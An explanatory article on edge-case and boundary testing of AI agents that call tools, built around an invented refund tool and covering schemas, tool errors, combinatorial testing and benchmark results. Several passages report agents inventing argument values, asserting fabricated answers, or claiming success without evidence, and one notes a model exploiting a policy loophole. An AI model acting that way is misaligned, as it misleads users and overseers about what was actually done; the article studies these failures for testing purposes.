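# Boundary-condition and edge-case testing of AI agents that call external tools

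## How agents call tools and what counts as an edge case

An AI agent is a language model that can use outside software, called *tools*, while it works on a request. A tool might be a database, a payment service or a file system. When a customer writes to a shop's support agent about a broken kettle, the model may look up the order with one tool and refund the payment with another. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments, and other software executes the call.

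Boundary-condition and edge-case testing examines how an agent behaves at or beyond the limits of what it normally encounters. An *edge case* may be an amount one cent over the permitted maximum, an order number the customer never gave, or a payment service that stops responding. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way. An agent also uses a language model to turn the person's words into calls to a program and the program's output into a reply, and each of these steps needs its own tests.

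### One turn of the agent loop

From here on, the example is `issue_refund`, an invented tool used by an online shop's support agent. Developers describe a tool to the model through a *tool schema*, a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, their types and their limits. The schema for `issue_refund` has five parameters.

| Parameter | Type | Permitted values | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
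| `order_id` | text | any text | yes |
| `amount` | number | 0.01 to 500.00 | yes |
| `currency` | text | USD, EUR or GBP | yes |
| `reason` | text | damaged, not_delivered, wrong_item or other | yes |
| `notify` | true or false | true sends the customer an email | no |

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model the conversation along with the schemas of the available tools, and receives a tool call. It executes the call, sends the model a second request that includes the output, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. The *harness* is the ordinary code in the application that parses the model's output, runs the tools and returns their responses to the model.

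Suppose the customer writes that the kettle from order 88213 arrived cracked and asks for the 40 dollars back. The model receives this message with the developer's instructions and the schema, and writes a call to `issue_refund` with `order_id` 88213, `amount` 40.00, `currency` USD and `reason` damaged. No money has moved yet, because the arguments are still a string in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the harness must parse that string before it can pass the values to the refund software. One reply from the model may contain no calls, one call or several, and OpenAI advises developers to assume several.

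The *tool response* is whatever comes back to the model after the call: data, an error message or nothing. The harness appends it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. *Handle tool calls*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an interface in which each call has an identifier that the response must repeat. The response's content is optional in this interface, so a harness can validly send the model an empty response.

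Either the model or the harness can cause a wrong refund. The model may copy the wrong order number, or the harness may drop the second of two calls. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

### How a failure reaches the model

When a tool fails, the loop continues. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. At the next request, which the paper calls the decision step, the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or reply in text.

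Some interfaces add a flag to the error message. In Anthropic's, the harness can set `is_error` to true beside a message such as one reporting that a required parameter is missing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which servers offer tools to models, has a similar flag, `isError`, but uses it for only one of two classes of failure. MCP's *Tools* (2026) defines a *protocol error* as a problem with the request itself, such as naming a tool that doesn't exist. A *tool execution error* covers a failed service, a value out of range or a broken business rule, and the server returns it as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, should pass execution errors on to the model. It may also pass on protocol errors, but the protocol's own TypeScript toolkit never shows them to the model, according to MCP's *Errors*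 page.

Whether the model can recover from a failed call depends mostly on the wording of the error message. If the refund server returns an error stating that order 88123 does not exist and lists the customer's recent orders, the model can find the transposed digits and try again. If the server returns only "Error", the model has no indication of what to correct.

The type of error a server reports also affects whether an agent can recover. Earlier Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance was ambiguous about invalid arguments, and some servers reported them as protocol errors. The MCP proposal that settled the question, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, gives an example from Cursor, a coding application. When a user gave only a day and a month, Cursor typically filled in 2024 as the year, then sent the same rejected call three times because the explanation never reached the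 model. The same model with the same bad argument can therefore recover in one harness and loop in another. To tell whether the model or the harness is at fault, a tester has to record both what the tool returned and what the model received.

### Four places where edge cases arise

An edge case can arise as early as the user's request. A customer may ask for a refund without giving an order number, ask for "half of it back", or ask for 600 dollars when the tool's limit is 500. In each case, the agent lacks a fact or cannot carry out the request as stated, even though nothing has failed technically.

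The model then writes the arguments. Even when the request is clear, it may write an amount of 500.01, leave out the currency or invent an order number. Some providers can prevent some of these errors. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model's output during generation to text that fits the schema, so the word "forty" cannot appear where a number belongs. Such modes often do not enforce numerical limits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists minimum and maximum as unsupported in its structured output. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that most of the company's helper libraries move such limits from the schema to the parameter's description. The 500.00 limit is then only advice to the model, which can still produce a call for 500.01 that a later check would have to catch.

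Some other rules cannot be expressed in a schema. The refund schema accepts any text as an order number, whether or not the order exists. Similarly, the schema for a flight-booking tool in the MCP proposal could specify the format of a date but could not require the date to be in the future. Sometimes a developer can remove the edge case instead of testing it. When an application already knows the order number, OpenAI recommends supplying it in code and giving the model a refund function with no parameters.

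The tool's response can be abnormal even when the call was correct. The refund service may time out. An order lookup may return an empty result, half of the order's items, or a price in the wrong currency. Under MCP, a server may also reply that it needs more input before it can finish. This reply is neither a success nor a failure, and the harness must collect the input and send the call again.

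Finally, the state of the workflow can make a valid call wrong. A refund of 40 dollars on order 88213 satisfies every limit in the schema but is still wrong if the shop refunded the order yesterday or the customer has not yet agreed to the amount. A *workflow boundary* is a point where an agent must check something before continuing. For example, Anthropic's illustrative test for a refund agent requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation to the customer. State can also expire. An MCP server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls, but the basket may no longer exist after a day without activity.

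### Basic terms of testing

Testers cannot try every refund amount or every combination of five parameters, so they group the inputs. An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that a program should treat alike, so testers can try one member instead of all of them. Numbers for `amount` fall into three classes: below 0.01, from 0.01 to 500.00, and above 500.00. A *boundary value* is at, just inside or just outside a limit of a permitted range. At the upper limit of this range, the boundary values are 499.99, 500.00 and 500.01. Mistakes are common at boundaries. For example, if a programmer writes "less than 500" instead of "at most 500", the program fails for 500.00 but for no other permitted amount.

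In *negative testing*, the tester deliberately supplies invalid input, such as a refund of minus 40 dollars, and expects a controlled rejection. *Fuzzing* uses a generator to produce large numbers of random or mutated inputs while the tester watches for crashes and broken rules. In *fault injection*, the tester leaves the request unchanged but makes a tool fail or return altered data, then observes how the agent responds. Fault injection is older than language models. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that engineers already introduce controlled failures into live services to expose weaknesses before customers find them.

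An *oracle* is the rule, program, person or model that decides whether a test run was correct. For a function that adds two numbers, the oracle can compare the output with the correct sum. An oracle for the refund agent should query the payment records, because the agent can report a refund that never took place. Anthropic similarly defines the outcome for a flight-booking agent as the reservation in the database rather than the agent's closing message.

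The question the tester asks the oracle also matters. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had two language models judge the same sample of 216 agent runs. The judges agreed on 67% of the runs when asked to sort them by kind of behaviour, such as retrying in a loop or drifting from the goal. They agreed on 94% when asked to compare each final answer with the known right answer and mark it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A *fabricated* answer here is a wrong or unsupported one that the agent asserts as fact.

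### Kinds of tool failure

A *visible failure* produces a clear signal, such as an error code or a timeout message. A *silent failure* produces a response that looks valid but is wrong, incomplete or out of date. Kraishan calls these loud and quiet failures. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls them explicit and implicit, and gives the example of a negative stock count after a delayed inventory update. A negative count at least looks odd, but a wrong result can also look plausible. In one run that Kaynar and colleagues describe, a file was truncated and the agent received only half of its rows. The agent reported total revenue across all rows as 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750.

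In Kraishan's experiments, agents treated a response as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible failure and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. The baseline for both figures is 26.8%, the share of fault-free trials in which agents also reported a problem, partly because the test environments produce some genuine errors of their own.

The other distinction is between *transient faults*, which clear when the agent repeats the call, and *permanent faults*, which do not. ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, combines this with the distinction between visible and silent faults, and the refund agent can encounter all four combinations. A payment service that is overloaded for a second is a visible, transient fault. A refusal because the agent's account lacks permission to issue refunds is visible and permanent. An order lookup that returns yesterday's status once, from a stale cache,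 is silent and transient. An order lookup that always converts prices at the wrong exchange rate is silent and permanent.

The tester knows which combination applies, but the agent has to infer it and cannot always do so from a single response. Kaynar and colleagues designed their test environment with this in mind. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases each have a one-half probability of clearing on a retry, while denied permissions and truncated results recur every time.

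### Why agents are harder to test than functions

Unlike most ordinary functions, an agent often returns different outputs when given the same input in the same state. When Kraishan repeatedly ran the same models on the same tasks without faults, two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If an agent goes wrong after an injected timeout, the timeout may not be the cause, so a tester needs repeated runs and a fault-free comparison before blaming the fault.

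Boundaries are harder to define for natural language than for numbers. A tester can step from 500.00 to 500.01 and know that no amount in whole cents lies between them, but there is no smallest step between "refund the kettle" and "I'd like something back for the kettle". A model may also respond differently to two sentences with the same meaning, so a tester cannot assume that they belong to one equivalence class.

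Often more than one behaviour is acceptable. When the customer asks for 600 dollars, the agent might decline, offer 500, or pass the conversation to a member of staff, and the shop may accept any of these. An oracle that accepts only one will mark good runs as failures. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, through a loophole in the airline's policy. The run was scored as a failure, though in Anthropic's view the customer got a better result than the one the test's designers had planned.

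### What a correct response can be

If the request lacks a fact that only the customer has, the agent should ask for it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists as a behaviour to test whether the agent asks a clarifying question or guesses when a prompt is underspecified. If the request breaks a rule, the agent should refuse and perhaps offer what the rule allows.

Woo and colleagues match the agent's next action to the kind of tool error. After a transient error, the agent should repeat the same call. After an error that names the faulty value, such as an amount above the limit, it should correct the call, provided that the correction still matches what the customer wants. After a denied permission, it should stop and tell the user. They leave the action open for a fourth group, which includes missing files, because the right action depends on the context. For permanent faults,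 ToolMaze adds the option of switching to an equivalent tool, or ending the task gracefully if none exists.

Retrying needs particular care when the tool moves money, because a refund may have gone through even if the call timed out. Woo and colleagues warn that repeating such a call can duplicate the payment. They would restrict automatic retries to calls that only read data, calls the agent can repeat without further effect, and calls the payment system protects against duplication. For other calls, the client should check what happened to the earlier attempt before retrying. An oracle for the refund agent should count refunds, because a run that issues two has failed even if the agent's final message confirms the refund.

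When nothing else works, an agent should report the failure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, observe that an agent can fail twice, once when a required tool fails and again when the agent claims success without evidence. Kaynar and colleagues score the two failures separately because an honest report that the data is unavailable leaves the task undone, but people and downstream programs can still act on it.

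## Deriving test cases from a tool's schema

A tool schema lists the parameters, their types and at least some of their limits, which is enough for a first set of test cases. The tester divides each parameter's values into equivalence classes, picks a few values from each class, mostly near the limits, and combines the values of different parameters into complete calls. Engineers developed this procedure for ordinary programs. Most of it works unchanged on the software that executes an agent's tool calls, but it works less well on the model that writes them.

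### From limits to test values

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses three boundary values for each limit. The refund tool's `amount` has two limits, so this gives six test values, which are each limit and the amounts one cent below and above it. A negative amount is the seventh, because a payment system that fails to reject it could turn a refund of minus 40 dollars into a charge.

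| `amount` | Correct result | A mistake this value can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| −40.00 | reject | no lower limit at all |
| 0.00 | reject | "at least 0" instead of "more than 0" |
| 0.01 | accept | "more than 0.01" instead of "at least 0.01" |
| 0.02 | accept | a lower limit set too high |
| 499.99 | accept | an upper limit set too low |
| 500.00 | accept | "less than 500" instead of "at most 500" |
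| 500.01 | reject | an upper limit set too high, or none |

A tester short of time can drop 0.02 and 499.99 first, since a mistake that affects them usually affects the limit beside them too. The values at the limits have to stay, because only they reveal a mix-up of "less than" and "at most".

Evenly spaced values are a poor substitute for boundary values, because a program changes its behaviour at the boundaries set by its specification. One of the guide's examples is an access system that treats office hours differently from the rest of the day. The time of day has 1,441 possible values in minutes. The guide reduces them to eight: the start and end of the day, and three values each around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

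The schema sets no limits for `order_id`, so the tester has to base the classes on how the refund service handles order numbers. Five reasonable classes are an order that belongs to the customer, an order that belongs to someone else, a number that doesn't exist, an empty string and a string of 10,000 characters. For `currency`, the tester can use the three permitted values and one that the shop doesn't support, such as JPY. The remaining classes are the four permitted values of `reason` and the three settings of `notify` (true, false and absent).

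### Extreme values for each type

Some values, such as zero, cause errors in so many programs that testers try them even when the schema mentions no limit. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes how, on the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

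| Type | Values to try | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text | empty string, single space, 10,000 characters, Arabic or Chinese script, emoji | the tool cuts the text short or finds no matching record |
| Number | zero, a negative number, 500.004 | rounding moves the value across a limit |
| Integer | −1, 2147483648, 9007199254740993 | the value overflows or loses its last digit |
| Fixed choice | `Damaged`, `not-delivered`, `broken` | the tool ignores the value or returns nothing |
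| List | no items, one item, repeated items, thousands of items | an empty filter matches every record |
| Optional field | absent, null, empty string, the text "false" | the tool applies the wrong default |
| Date and time | 29 February, midnight, the hour when clocks change | the date shifts by a day or doesn't exist |

The integer 9007199254740993 is one more than 2^53. Many programs store numbers in a format called a *double*, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2^53, a double can hold only even integers, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. JavaScript reads every number in JSON as a double by default, while Python keeps integers exact. If a shop used integers this large as order numbers, the model could write the correct one and a JavaScript harness could still refund a different order without reporting an error. Storing order numbers as text, as the schema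 for `issue_refund` does, avoids the problem.

Software can store the letter "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a simple comparison treats them as different, so a search for a customer named René may find nothing. Programs also measure length differently. A basic smiley emoji can count as one character, two units or four bytes, so a name can pass a length check in the harness and fail the same check in the service.

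Many services treat an absent field differently from a null one. If `notify` is absent, the service may apply its default. If it is null, the service may apply the default, reject the call or erase a stored preference. The string "false" is riskier, because several programming languages treat any non-empty string as true, and the customer would then receive an unwanted email.

For dates, a tester should try 29 February in both a leap year and an ordinary year. Time zones matter when a rule has a deadline. If a customer in New York requests a refund at 11.30 p.m. on 31 March, the last day of the return period, a server that uses Coordinated Universal Time, as many do, will record the request at 3.30 a.m. on 1 April.

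These extremes target mistakes that programmers make, but a model makes other mistakes, such as writing a sensible word that the tool doesn't recognise. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ten families of altered values, built to imitate what a language model would plausibly write. A program derives the variants from the schema and a short list of synonyms. Several families alter a permitted value slightly: `vp` becomes `vice_president`, `VP` or `vps`, and `c_suite` becomes `c-suite`. Others change the format of a range, put quotation marks around a number or rename the parameter itself. For the refund tool, the same approach would produce `undelivered` for `not_delivered` and `order_number` for `order_id`.

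### Counting the combinations

A fault may appear only when two or more parameters take particular values together. With 5 classes of `order_id`, 7 amounts, 4 currencies, 4 reasons and 3 settings of `notify`, there are 5 × 7 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,680 combinations.

A tester can bypass the model and send all 1,680 calls to a test copy of the refund service. Each call takes a fraction of a second, and one attempt per combination is usually enough because the service is ordinary software. This tests how the service handles bad arguments, but it doesn't show whether the agent would send them or what the agent would do with the service's response.

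Testing the agent also requires varying the tool's response. Tests could cover ten kinds of response: a success, an empty response, a timeout, a service error, a denied permission, a rejected argument, an incomplete result, an out-of-date result, a wrong value and a request for more input. Including them raises the number of combinations to 16,800. Agents also vary from run to run, and repeating each combination ten times to account for this brings the total to 168,000 runs. For a single tool with five parameters, the runs would take 58 days if done one after another at 30 seconds each.

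The tester also can't set the arguments directly, because the model writes them. A customer's message can ask for 500.01 dollars, but no ordinary message makes the model send null for `notify`. When a request is over the limit, a good agent may explain the limit without calling the tool. Some of the 16,800 combinations therefore never occur in a full run, and the tester must write those calls by hand to test them.

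### Covering every pair of values

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values within each small group of factors, instead of every combination across all factors. The simplest form, *pairwise testing*, covers every pair of values from any two factors. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair.

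| Test | `currency` | `reason` | `notify` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USD | damaged | true |
| 2 | USD | other | false |
| 3 | EUR | damaged | false |
| 4 | EUR | other | true |

Any two columns of this table contain all four possible pairs of values. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because each one covers several pairs at once. A test of the refund agent sets six factors, the five parameters and the tool response, and so covers 15 pairs. A pairwise suite for this agent needs at least 10 × 7 = 70 tests, because each of the 10 responses must be tested with each of the 7 amounts, and one test can contain only one such pair. This is more than the roughly 30 tests you would get by dividing the total of 437 pairs by 15. At ten repetitions each, 70 tests take 700 runs instead of 168,000.

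Testers can also cover every combination of values for any three or more factors. Such a set of tests is a *covering array*, and the number of factors it combines is its *strength*. The minimum size at strength three is found by multiplying the numbers of values of the three largest factors, so the refund agent needs at least 350 tests. At strength four, it needs at least 1,400. Size grows quickly with strength but slowly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues describe a control panel with 34 on-off switches and about 17 billion possible settings, for which 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches. They also report that random tests can reach the same coverage, but that it takes more of them. For ten parameters with four values each, a covering array of strength three has 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

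If one test contains two invalid values, such as 500.01 and JPY, the service may reject the amount and never check the currency, which hides any fault in the currency check. Testers therefore usually put only one invalid value in each test. Some pairs are also impossible. If the harness rejects 500.01 before calling the refund service, that amount can never occur with a service timeout. Kuhn and colleagues warn against deleting impossible tests from a finished suite, because each one may also contain the only instance of a valid pair. Their tool for generating suites instead accepts a list of forbidden combinations and covers the remaining pairs in tests that avoid them.

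### How many factors cause a fault in ordinary software

Pairwise testing is worthwhile only if most faults depend on one or two factors. Researchers at NIST began collecting evidence on this in 1999. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo read 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions each failure required. They compared the results with earlier data on medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide adds two sets of faults, from network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table below gives the cumulative percentage of failures that each number of factors could trigger.

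| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

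No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the *interaction rule*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

The same table shows why testing only pairs is risky. A pairwise suite could have missed 3% of the medical-device failures, 30% of the web-server failures and 47% of the failures in the collision-avoidance system, where researchers had planted the faults. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recall records had enough detail to count the conditions, and the browser and server reports were sometimes unclear about which conditions mattered.

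The older system most like an agent is the Remote Agent Experiment, a program that planned and carried out operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, its testers found that pairwise tests detected over 80% of two classes of planning faults but only about half of the faults in the engine and interfaces.

### Why the rule may not hold for language models

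Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the interaction rule may result from how programs branch. Programs choose what to do by checking conditions, such as "if the amount is over 500, reject it", and few of these conditions involve many variables. A test needs only a simple combination of inputs to reach a fault behind a simple condition. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% contained one variable and 94% contained no more than two.

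A language model has no such list of conditions. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* notes that a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of input, not on the logic and decisions of conventional software. The rule may still apply to the harness and the refund service, which are conventional, but the usual explanation for it doesn't extend to the model. *TestifAI* (2026) observes that researchers testing deep learning systems have used combinatorial methods to produce varied inputs without modelling how interactions affect behaviour.

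A few experiments have examined interactions in language models directly. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied three parts of a programming prompt: the required output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. They tested three levels of each part, in all 27 combinations, on 164 problems with five OpenAI models. They then compared the effect of changing all three parts together with the sum of the effects of changing each alone. In the GPT-4o family, success rates were 3 to 12 percentage points lower than the sum predicted. The GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect, and a required format improved the results of o3-mini, a reasoning model.

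The experiment shows that testing one factor at a time can miss a serious problem. It doesn't show that pairwise testing would miss it, because the analysis subtracted only single-factor effects, and interactions between pairs of factors may account for most of the shortfall. The models are also old, and the task was writing code without tools.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked words in multiple-choice questions and measured how the model's confidence in the right answer changed. They used this to calculate how much each combination of words contributed to the output. A small share of the combinations accounted for most of the output, which gives some support for testing only a few. But combinations of many words had the least stable contributions when the researchers made trivial changes to the prompt, such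 as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Larger models and models with further training were more stable overall, mostly because combinations of few words became steadier. The result is only indirect evidence about tool calls, because all 50 models were open-weight and a word in a question is a much smaller unit than a factor such as `amount`.

A more basic difficulty is that a model often fails on a given combination only some of the time. In conventional software, a faulty combination usually fails every time, so one test is enough. If a combination makes an agent fail in one run out of eight, a single test will miss the failure seven times out of eight, and ten repetitions will still miss it about a quarter of the time. A pairwise suite can therefore cover every pair and still miss many of an agent's failures.

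NIST nevertheless recommends combinatorial coverage for autonomous systems, because measures based on code structure don't apply to neural networks and input coverage may be the only measure available. It suggests covering all five- to seven-way combinations. For the refund agent, with six factors, even five-way coverage needs at least 5,600 tests, a third of all possible combinations. A more practical plan is to cover all pairs, repeat each test, and cover larger combinations of the few factors that can cause the most harm, such as the amount, the order and the tool response.

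### Limits that the schema omits

The method also depends on the schema stating the limits, and most schemas don't. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 15.2% of the parameters declared any constraint that a program could check, and 1.1% declared a minimum or maximum. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared only in a sentence for human readers.

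*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no fatal schema errors in 2,766 agent tools from 195 servers, so the schemas are at least well formed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which covers 1,856 tools, found that 77% of parameter descriptions included constraints such as input requirements. A tester who reads only the types and numerical limits will miss many of these constraints. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model write test cases at numerical and string-length limits, based on a summary of the schema.

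Leaving a limit out of the schema also makes mistakes harder to notice. Li and colleagues sent altered values to commercial services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the constraint, the caller received an error in all 111 cases. When only prose stated it, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. They reached the services through Monid, an intermediary company they are affiliated with, and Monid's own schema check produced 110 of the 111 errors. The difference therefore arises mostly because an automatic check can enforce only what the schema contains.

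To detect silent failures without knowing the right answer, the paper compares three calls: one with a valid value, one with the altered value and one without the parameter. In a search for people by job title and company size, the correct format for 51 to 200 employees was "51,200". Writing "51-200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the size out, because the service had discarded the filter and still reported success.

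Sometimes improving the schema is better than testing around it. Twelve models used a search tool whose description gave one permitted department name as an example and left out the other 17. None of their 88 attempts used a permitted name. When the schema listed the permitted names, all 89 attempts used one.

A schema can't state some of the limits that matter most to the shop. For a refund on a 40-dollar kettle, the important boundary is the price of the order, so a tester should try 39.99, 40.00 and 40.01. This boundary changes with every order, so the tester has to take it from the shop's records and refund policy.

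### Requests and earlier calls

Customers' sentences have no predefined classes, so a tester has to invent features to vary, such as whether the message states an amount, whether it mentions one order or two, and which language it uses. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, searches a space of such features that is too large to cover fully and compares its results with a four-way combinatorial suite's. Coverage depends on which features the tester thinks of. If no feature represents sarcasm, a suite can cover every pair of features without including a sarcastic customer.

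Even a perfect set of argument values can miss an error in how a model translates a request into a tool call. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars with a tool whose description listed only "used or new". The tool also accepted `cpo`, the correct code, but all 23 calls passed `used`. Each call was valid and returned real cars, and the comparison of three calls couldn't detect the error. Finding it requires an oracle that checks each call against the customer's request.

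Classical test design also treats each call in isolation, so it would miss two $30 refunds on a $40 order. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned in 2004 that combinatorial testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events.

Covering arrays for sequences address part of this problem by including every order of any three events. Four events need only six sequences out of 24 possible orders. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, used these six to reorder the options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model. In several cases, at least half of the reorderings changed the model's answer. A tester could reorder the steps of a refund in the same way. But a sequence of events doesn't include how much money the shop has already returned, so tests that depend on the state of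 a conversation also need a model of that state.

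## Experiments with missing, extreme and malformed inputs

An agent can call a tool with a wrong argument even when the request is clear and complete. Researchers usually sort these errors into classes by what is wrong with the call. The main difference between the classes is whether a program can detect the error without knowing what the customer wanted.

### Classes of argument error

| Class | Faulty call to `issue_refund` | Can a schema check catch it? |
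|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | no `currency` | yes |
| Wrong parameter name | `order_number` instead of `order_id` | yes |
| Invented parameter | an extra `refund_method` | yes, if the schema forbids extra parameters |
| Wrong type | `amount` is the text "forty" | yes |
| Wrong value | order 88123 instead of 88213 | only if the value breaks a stated limit |
| Invented value | an order number the customer never gave | only if the value breaks a stated limit |

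In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) measured most of these classes on commercial software. They built tools from 88 REST APIs, the web interfaces through which much business software exchanges data. The APIs came from a ticketing system, a business database and a sales platform. One model wrote 747 test calls, and the same model and a smaller one trained for the task rewrote them as sentences a user might type. An agent received each sentence with a set of similar tools, and the researchers compared its call with the original. To compare two models, they kept the 629 sentences that conveyed the original call accurately, so the agent nearly always had the values it needed.

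Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, made a similar count for 18 open-weight models. They used 750 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test set with short, clean schemas. The last column below shows the most accurate of the 18, watt-tool-70B.

| Percentage of cases | Mistral-Large, REST APIs | Llama-3.1-405B, REST APIs | watt-tool-70B, Berkeley |
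|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | 9 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Wrong or invented name | 1 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong type | 20 | 45 | 2.8 |
| Wrong value | 18 | 44 | 4.1 |
| No error | 53 | 35 | 91.2 |

The columns do not rank the models, because the commercial tools were much harder, some with more than 15 parameters. One case could also count towards several rows. In both studies, though, wrong types and wrong values outnumber missing parameters. Wrong values also persist in larger models. In the Berkeley test, 8-billion-parameter models wrote a wrong value in 4.8% to 7.2% of cases, and 70-billion-parameter models did so in 4.1% to 6.0%.

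Some of the errors on the commercial tools may be harmless. Bandlamudi and colleagues counted "John Doe" as a wrong value when the user had typed "john doe", and a single string as a wrong type when the tool expected a one-item list. Some services accept either form, but Li and colleagues found that others silently discard values they don't recognise, so a tester has to check how the service behaves before dismissing such an error.

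The wording of the request also affected the results. Agents made no error in 92% of cases when the request listed the parameters one by one, but in only 65% when the wording was most natural. A tester who writes requests in the schema's vocabulary will therefore overestimate how well the agent handles customers' requests.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that the REST classification overlaps substantially with ToolScan, a 2024 list of seven error types. ToolScan also includes errors outside the arguments, such as repeating a call or making too few calls.

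### Values the agent does not have

When a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, the agent lacks a value for a required parameter. NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test with ambiguous user instructions, examined how models handle such omissions. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. The suggested cause was training on next-token prediction, which teaches a model to continue a text plausibly whether or not it has the facts.

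*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) examined a related failure in seven newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its tests use generated functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`. Each function returns the correct number only if its inputs are correct, and most of those inputs have to come from other functions. The agent starts with a few known values and has to work out which functions to call, and in what order, to reach a target value. It can obtain every missing value by making another call, so it never needs to guess.

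The agents still guessed. Depending on the model, 66.8% to 81.3% of the faulty calls used a variable whose value the agent had not yet obtained. The shop's agent would make the same error if it issued a refund before looking up what the customer paid. Nearly all the other faulty calls used an incorrect value for a variable the agent had obtained. Calls with the wrong number of arguments made up less than 1% of the errors, and calls to functions that don't exist made up at most 2.4%.

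These are percentages of calls, so one long failed run can contribute many errors. The test environment also makes recovery difficult, because a function given wrong inputs returns a random number instead of an error message, and the agent may use that number in its next call. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that required five functions and 15.0% of those that required 20.

Part of the difficulty was keeping track of known values. When each response repeated every value the agent had received so far, GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, although the agent had no new information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The experiment shows that models from 2025 still filled in values they didn't have. Because the models had no user to consult, it doesn't show whether they had become more willing to ask for them.

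In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) counted missing parameters directly. Their benchmark imitates an escape room where the agent must use unfamiliar tools, such as a checksum calculator or a file extractor, and pass the output of one to the next. The difficulty level is the number of linked tools and items. Unlike the functions in the previous experiment, this environment shows the agent which parameters were wrong. The table gives the average number of calls per task that left out a required parameter, for six of the eleven models in the error analysis.

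| Model | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 15 | Level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

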